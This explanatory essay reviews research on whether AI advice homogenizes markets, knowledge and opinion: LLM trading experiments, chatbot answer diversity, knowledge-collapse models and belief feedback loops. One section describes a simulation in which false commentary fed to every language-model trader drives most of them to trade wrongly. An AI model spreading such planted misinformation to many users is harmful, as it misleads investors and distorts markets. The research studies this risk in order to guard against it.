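When language models make the trading decisions themselves, they copy one another less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a laboratory experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. Participants traded an asset whose value they didn't know. Each saw a private signal, a colour that hinted whether the value was high or low, and could also see how others had traded.

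Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to two versions of Anthropic's Claude, one of Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova Pro. The table shows the range of results across versions of the experiment.

| | AI agents | Financial professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on private information | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in an information cascade | 0–9% | about 20% |

When the AI agents did disregard their own signals, they usually traded against the market trend instead of following it. They relied too heavily on their signals and lost some profit by neglecting the useful information that other people's trades can contain. When Hansen and Lee explained how to maximize profits, the agents followed others more often where it was profitable, but were still reluctant to do so.

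The agents' good performance was also fragile. In most versions, the signals had neutral colours. Using green for a probable high value and red for a probable low one made little difference, but when Hansen and Lee swapped the meanings, the models made very few rational decisions. They had presumably learned from human writing that red means bad news. Four models with the same association would all make this mistake, even without copying one another.

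Market experiments with AI agents have had mixed results. Hansen and Lee mention one in which language models kept prices close to an asset's true value. But *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market with such agents will develop a price bubble, and that agents trying to maximize their earnings may make prices more volatile.

### How less imitation can go with more shared error

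Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly, as ignoring private information to follow the market, and leave the effects of many traders using similar models to other researchers. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Xiaoxue He's claim. Each agent in the experiment received its own signal, but investors who ask the same assistant about a company may get their signals from one source.

Suppose two offices each have 100 investors deciding whether to sell a share after an earnings report. In the first, 80 people read the report for themselves, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of misreading it. The other 20 wait and follow the majority. About 24 people make the wrong decision, but the majority is almost never wrong.

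In the second office, everyone asks the same assistant, which misreads one report in ten, and nobody looks at what colleagues are doing. The average number of wrong decisions falls from 24 to 10, but when the assistant misreads a report, all 100 people make the wrong decision. The second office would still have a perfect record by Hansen and Lee's measure, because everyone acted on the information they had.

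Better-informed people can break a cascade, but nobody in the second office has different information. A trader outside the office could still profit by buying from all 100 if she recognized the mistake and had enough money.

### A simulated market with one false story

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026), Ross, So and colleagues simulated a market in which the agents could be accurate or all be wrong at once. The market ran for 100 rounds and had one asset, whose true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were copies of one language model, and each copy received recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemini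 2.0, each in its own market.

As the models replaced the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. With only AI agents in the market, the average gap between the two was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The agents' similarity helped because they all corrected the price in the same direction.

In another version, every agent also received eight comments per round saying the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and advising the agent to trade on a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, the agents should have bought. But an agent that took 25 percent off 120 got 90, decided the asset was too expensive and sold. With only AI agents trading, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of buy and sell orders in the right direction fell from 100 percent with harmless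 commentary to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet.

Volatility rose as the share of AI agents increased, even when the commentary was harmless. The agents made the price more accurate on average but less steady, so whether this counts as lower risk depends on whether an investor cares more about accuracy or steadiness.

The result with false commentary is close to a worst case. The comments told agents how to trade, every agent saw them in every round, and the market had no other informed traders to profit from the mistake. The design also partly explains the good result, since the agents normally received an estimate close to the truth. The simulation is still useful because it separates the quality of the agents from the quality of what they all read. An assistant that searches the web could give millions of investors the same false report, even if it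 reasons well.

Ross and colleagues also compared how seven models traded in 64 made-up situations. After removing each model's response to the gap between price and value, they found that the rest of their trading behaviour was more similar among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Applying the same formula that limits the accuracy of a crowd, their figures imply that a market with any number of such models would be no steadier than one with about two independent models.

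The evidence for the link with capability is limited, because seven models provide only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, which would hide what they have in common. Some of the shared behaviour could be sensible too, because the method counts any similar response to trends or analysts' views as unrelated to correcting the price.

### What central banks say

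Official bodies now treat shared AI advice as a possible threat to financial stability. Xiaoxue He reports that the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board all warned about AI-related herding in 2024 or 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) add the European Central Bank to this list. Both papers describe the risk as emerging, and Xiaoxue He writes that direct evidence had been lacking. In the United States, Michael Clements of the Government Accountability Office told Fortune that herding could result if only a few companies provided the models, many of which learn from the same data.

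Central banks haven't agreed on how AI will affect herding. Hansen and Lee's results suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles, though their paper doesn't represent the Federal Reserve's views. In December 2025, an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, published a report on AI and systemic risk. Ross and colleagues cite it for the concern that institutions using similar models will behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on faulty output.

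Robin Lumsdaine, who co-wrote that report, chaired a discussion at a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference in May 2026. In the transcript, Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky describes simulations in which markets began to move in step once adaptive AI traders made up about 6 percent of a market. He called the work purely experimental. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, was concerned that traders who use AI to extract information from market prices may make it less profitable to investigate companies directly, so fewer people will do it. The market would then lose private knowledge even if no two AI systems made the same mistake.

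Meng and Chen estimate that AI adoption by large investment managers makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. In their model, correlated signals make prices more volatile but amplify extreme losses only if AI predictions also influence what they predict. The estimate assumes that about 70 percent of institutions rely on AI, which Meng and Chen infer from how similar the institutions' holdings have become. Funds can also hold similar shares because they follow the same index, so the estimate could overstate how much of the risk comes from AI.

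## How wide a range of claims chatbots pass on

A trader can profit from a mistake everyone else makes only if she knows something they don't. Other groups also need members with different information to correct their errors, and how much people's information differs depends partly on how varied chatbots' answers are. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release of September 26, warned that chatbots offer a much narrower range of knowledge than a web search does. The study behind it, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), measured how many different claims language models make about the same topic.

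### From answers to claims

Wright and colleagues chose 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They sent 200 differently worded requests about each one, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, to 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. This produced 1.7 million answers.

Another language model then split the answers into about 70 million separate claims. Software grouped claims as having the same meaning if each implied the other. For example, "The Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall came down in 1989" count as one claim. Comparing sentences by overall similarity would have been less reliable, because sentences that contradict each other can still score high. On a standard measure where identical sentences score 1, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added score 0.94.

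The diversity score takes account of how often each claim appears. If p is one claim's share of all the claims made about a topic, the score is:

Diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

This gives an effective number of claims. A score of 4 means the answers are as varied as if they consisted of four equally common claims. The table shows some invented cases in which a model makes only four different claims about a topic.

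| Shares of the four claims | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.0 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3.6 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.2 |

A longer sample usually contains more rare claims, which could make a model look more varied than it is. Wright and colleagues therefore cut the samples down so that each covered about the same estimated share of its source's claims.

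### What the 27 models passed on

For comparison, the researchers collected up to 40 of Google's top results for each topic and scored them in the same way. The web pages averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621. The press release describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 percent less varied, but 18.7 percent is how much higher the search score is. GPT-5's score is about 15.7 percent lower. The true gap could be larger, since the web sample was less complete than the models' samples. It could also be smaller, because the software sometimes failed to match claims with the same meaning, probably more often with 40 authors than with one model.

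Newer models generally passed on a wider range of claims than older ones. Scores rose in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, and the largest increases were in Google's Gemma 3 and GPT-5. None of the models tested is current, so the gap may have changed since.

Most models scored much further below the web pages than GPT-5 did. Wright and colleagues statistically estimate that models scored about 940 on average when they relied on what they had learned in training. When the software first fetched web pages and gave the model relevant passages, the average was about 1,600, still only half the search score.

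Larger models were less varied. Without web pages, the estimates are about 1,130 for small models, 910 for medium ones and 724 for large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat the same material. Alternatively, small models may make more mistakes, which would raise their scores because false claims count the same as true ones. For example, inventing a new date for the fall of the Berlin Wall in every answer would raise a model's score.

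Web pages added the most variety to the models' claims on general topics and on topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, and models gained more variety where the pages found were themselves more varied (a correlation of 0.73 across 13 groups of topics). In a separate comparison with Wikipedia, the models' claims matched the English version significantly better than the local-language version for five of eight countries. The local-language version was not a significantly better match for any of the eight. Someone who asks in English about a Brazilian president may therefore miss much of what Brazilians have written about her.

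### What people read before they had chatbots

Few people read 40 web pages about a topic. Many used to open one search result, and many others looked nothing up. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of models that retrieve their own writing, points out that people who relied on Google's top results already drew on the same sources.

Suppose half of all readers open only the first result, a fifth only the second and a tenth only the third, while the rest spread evenly over ten other pages. By the diversity formula, their reading is as varied as if they were split equally among 5.4 pages, not 40. The study may overstate the variety of chatbot use as well, since real users probably don't ask about a topic in 200 equally common ways. To find out whether chatbots have narrowed what people see, researchers would have to compare the pages people used to open with the replies they now receive.

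An individual may see a wider range of claims than before even if the range across the whole population narrows. A chatbot answer that draws on five web pages can tell a user more than the one page they would have opened, and almost any sensible answer adds something for a person who would not have searched.

### Similar answers to open questions

Wright and colleagues studied factual claims. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covers requests with many acceptable answers, such as a motto or a product description. The researchers took 100 requests from real conversations with chatbots and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. Software turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers calculated how similar the lists were, with a score of 1 for identical lists.

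When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's models wrote word-for-word identical mottos for a page about wealth and self-help. Asking a second chatbot may therefore add little, as the earlier matching experiments also suggested.

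These scores should be compared with the scores of answers that express different ideas about the same subject. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but two people who write about the same subject will always sound more alike than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the answers of 43 of the models and looked for pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8.

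Some excess similarity remains. Jiang and colleagues found that 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to add variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5 percent of the metaphors about time in their own sample of 15 newer models involved a river. But rivers are among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but dropped it because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

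They also told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would write. With these instructions, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

How much chatbots appear to have improved also depends on the measure. When Wright and colleagues applied Jiang and colleagues' method to their own data, most of the improvement over time disappeared, as did the effects of model size and web pages. The method measures overall similarity, which seems too coarse to detect changes in the facts an answer contains.

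### When similarity loses information

When a question has one true answer, such as the date the Berlin Wall fell, nothing is lost if every chatbot gives it. Different answers would only add errors. Similar product descriptions don't hide facts from anyone, though they may be dull and bad for companies that want to stand out.

A group loses information when its members all hear the same few of many true and relevant facts. Suppose 50 facts bear on whether a town should build a tram line, and each member of a ten-person committee asks a chatbot and learns ten of them. If the chatbot picks ten facts at random each time, the committee will together know about 45. If it gives everyone the same eight facts and two random ones, they will know about 24, and if all the answers are identical, they will know ten. Each member knows ten facts in every case, so none of them would notice the difference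 until they met.

The facts a chatbot leaves out matter if one of them would have changed the user's decision. The loss is greater when people disagree about values, because a standard selection can omit the considerations that matter most to a minority. The standard facts may still be the most important ones, and a chatbot that chose facts at random would give poor advice.

### A model of knowledge collapse

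Chatbots could also reduce the amount of new knowledge people produce. A programmer who solves a rare problem may explain the solution on a public site, where other people and later AI models can learn from it. If a chatbot solves the problem for her, she may never write that explanation. Researchers call the possible long-run result "knowledge collapse."

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this process mathematically. In each period, a new group of people make decisions that require both general and specific knowledge, and the specific knowledge is useless without the general. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how a disease works and specific knowledge of the patient.

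Learning takes effort, and the same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. The doctor benefits from understanding her patient better. She also adds slightly to general knowledge, which everyone inherits in the next period, but she gets no reward for doing so. AI gives her advice about the patient but adds nothing to general knowledge.

Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured as a precision, and G(X) the chance that a decision-maker gets the general part right. Let g be how much a little more information would improve her chance of getting the specific part right. Better AI advice lowers g, because she already knows more about her own case. Leaving out constants, she chooses this amount of effort:

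Effort = (G(X) × g)^ε

The exponent ε is the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond to rewards. If ε is 4, a 10 percent cut in the reward for learning reduces effort by about a third. General knowledge then changes as follows:

Next period's X = 1 / (s + 1 / (X + k × effort))

Here k is how well society pools what people learn, and s is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Having more general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, and that effort adds to general knowledge. AI weakens this cycle by lowering g.

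Whether knowledge can disappear depends on what happens when the stock of knowledge, X, is already small. The amount that becomes obsolete each period is then roughly proportional to X², and G(X) is roughly proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X raised to the power ε/2. If ε is above 4, the exponent is greater than 2, so effort shrinks faster than the losses it has to replace and a small stock dwindles toward zero. If ε is below 4, a small stock grows.

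When ε is above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate AI is. Below a certain accuracy, society keeps a large stock of knowledge if it starts with enough, but loses it all if it starts with too little. Above that accuracy, knowledge collapses no matter how much society starts with.

An example with invented values shows how sudden this can be. If ε is 10, s is 0.2 and each person's effort adds only a little to what she knows about her own case, then with a suitable k, general knowledge settles at 3.04 without AI, provided it starts above about 1.03. AI advice that lowers g by slightly more than 4 percent removes this stable level, and general knowledge falls to zero. If ε were 2, with k adjusted so that general knowledge still settled at 3.04 without AI, a 4 percent cut in g would lower it only to 2.96.

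Better pooling always helps, but more accurate AI can still do harm when ε is below 4. Acemoglu and colleagues show, under a mild extra condition, that improvements beyond a certain level of accuracy leave people worse off in the long run, because the loss from poorer general knowledge outweighs the gain from slightly better personal advice.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Acemoglu and colleagues give no estimate of ε, so their model shows that collapse is possible but not that it is likely. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, makes this one of its main objections and also challenges the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption is already false in mathematics, where AI systems find new proofs and software checks them.

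Acemoglu and colleagues consider this case in an extension. If AI adds some general knowledge in each period, the stock can't fall to zero, though it may settle at a low level. In another extension, AI also helps society pool what people learn. General knowledge still shrinks toward zero as AI becomes very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort.

Collapse is also less likely if people can produce general knowledge without learning much about their own case, as salaried researchers do. If doubling the effort on one's own case adds less than double the general knowledge, ε must be higher than 4 for a collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and that generations don't overlap. Real societies include older people who can teach, and enthusiasts who would keep learning for little reward.

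Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. The critique cites a 25 percent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a similar decline in reading and writing on Wikipedia for subjects that ChatGPT handles well. But a fall in posts overstates the loss of knowledge if most of the missing questions were routine ones the site had already answered.

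### Chatbot answers as source material

The model treats AI's accuracy as fixed, so it leaves out what happens when later AI systems learn from a poorer human record. A chatbot's answers can also become its own sources. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse*, answers became narrower when a model retrieved pages it had written. The same could happen if a journalist asked ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then wrote the article herself. Software that detects AI-written text would not catch this, because only the list came from ChatGPT.

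Training on AI-written text may be less of a problem than people often suggest. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on "model collapse", the decline in quality when models learn from earlier models' output. They concluded that several of the best-known predicted declines depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy for developers to avoid.

A feedback loop could also make people too confident. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modeled a group of users who each gather evidence about an unknown quantity and share their beliefs with one AI model, which combines them and reports the result back to everyone. Users treat the report as independent evidence even though it includes their views, so they count the same evidence again in each round.

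The outcome depends on how much of this confidence comes back. Suppose the AI model gives each user's belief a weight of u, and each user gives the AI model's belief a weight of v. With n users, one round trip multiplies confidence by n × u × v. If this product is above 1, confidence grows so fast that new evidence can't correct an early mistake, and the group settles on a false value. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1. Real users might discount what the AI model tells them if they knew where it came from, and an AI model with its own sources could break the loop.

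One company's model serving everyone may also do worse than several specialized ones. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its mathematical model, replacing local AI systems with a single global one makes people learn less about at least one subject.

### When a chatbot's view becomes a person's own

People can read the same answers without coming to believe the same things. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets out three conditions for a chatbot's view to become a person's own: the chatbot's answer must be part of the reason she adopts the belief, she must act on the belief or use it in her reasoning, and it must last and guide what she does in other situations.

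In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket. He keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see himself as the kind of person who does. He would have chosen the cheaper Aldi, where most of his friends shop, if he had thought about it. If he had asked the chatbot to compare prices and then decided for himself, he would have delegated only the research.

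The last condition affects whether a company can correct a shared mistake by updating the model. If people look up the answer each time they need it, the update can correct the mistake for everyone. If they have made the belief their own, they may keep it after the update. Guingrich and colleagues offer only definitions and don't estimate how often any of this happens.

### Whether opinions have narrowed

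Evidence of more uniform writing is easier to find than evidence of more uniform beliefs, and people who write similar essays may still disagree about the subject. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people who wrote with AI help produced more similar texts, even when they used different companies' models. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) is a review that also covers perspectives and reasoning. It concludes that the evidence of narrowing outweighs the evidence of added diversity, but that much remains unknown.

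Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to research a debated question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a chatbot or web search. Participants listed arguments and explained their opinion before and after. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they listed or how well they reasoned. The paper also cites a set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries ended up with shallower knowledge than those who searched the web.

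Other experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds, but this doesn't necessarily bring people into agreement with each other. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a proposal with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent of those whose chatbot was balanced. At the start, 42 of the 83 supported the proposal and 37 opposed it. If 59 percent of each side had switched to the other, about 39 would have supported it and 40 opposed it, leaving the group about as divided as before.

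Simulations suggest that chatbots bring opinions closer together. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral language model drew group discussions away from extreme positions, as the chatbots did in Burn-Murdoch's test. But in both studies, language models also played the people, and they represent a varied public poorly. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that when models imitate members of a social group, the opinions they give vary much less than those of real people.

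Qiu and colleagues come closest to measuring this in everyday use. In chatbot conversations, they found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. In some cases, variety rose over time. The drops are consistent with the feedback loop they propose, but a new version can also attract different users or different kinds of work, and messages such as requests for spreadsheet help are weak evidence of what users believe.

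A better test would assign some people at random to use a chatbot for several months, ask everyone the same questions before and after, and compare how much the spread of opinion changed in each group. None of these studies did this. Ordinary opinion surveys would probably miss a modest effect. If one person in ten moved a fifth of the way toward the average opinion, the standard deviation of opinion would fall by only about 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that, pollsters would need roughly 24,000 people in each of two surveys, and they still could not tell whether chatbots were the cause.
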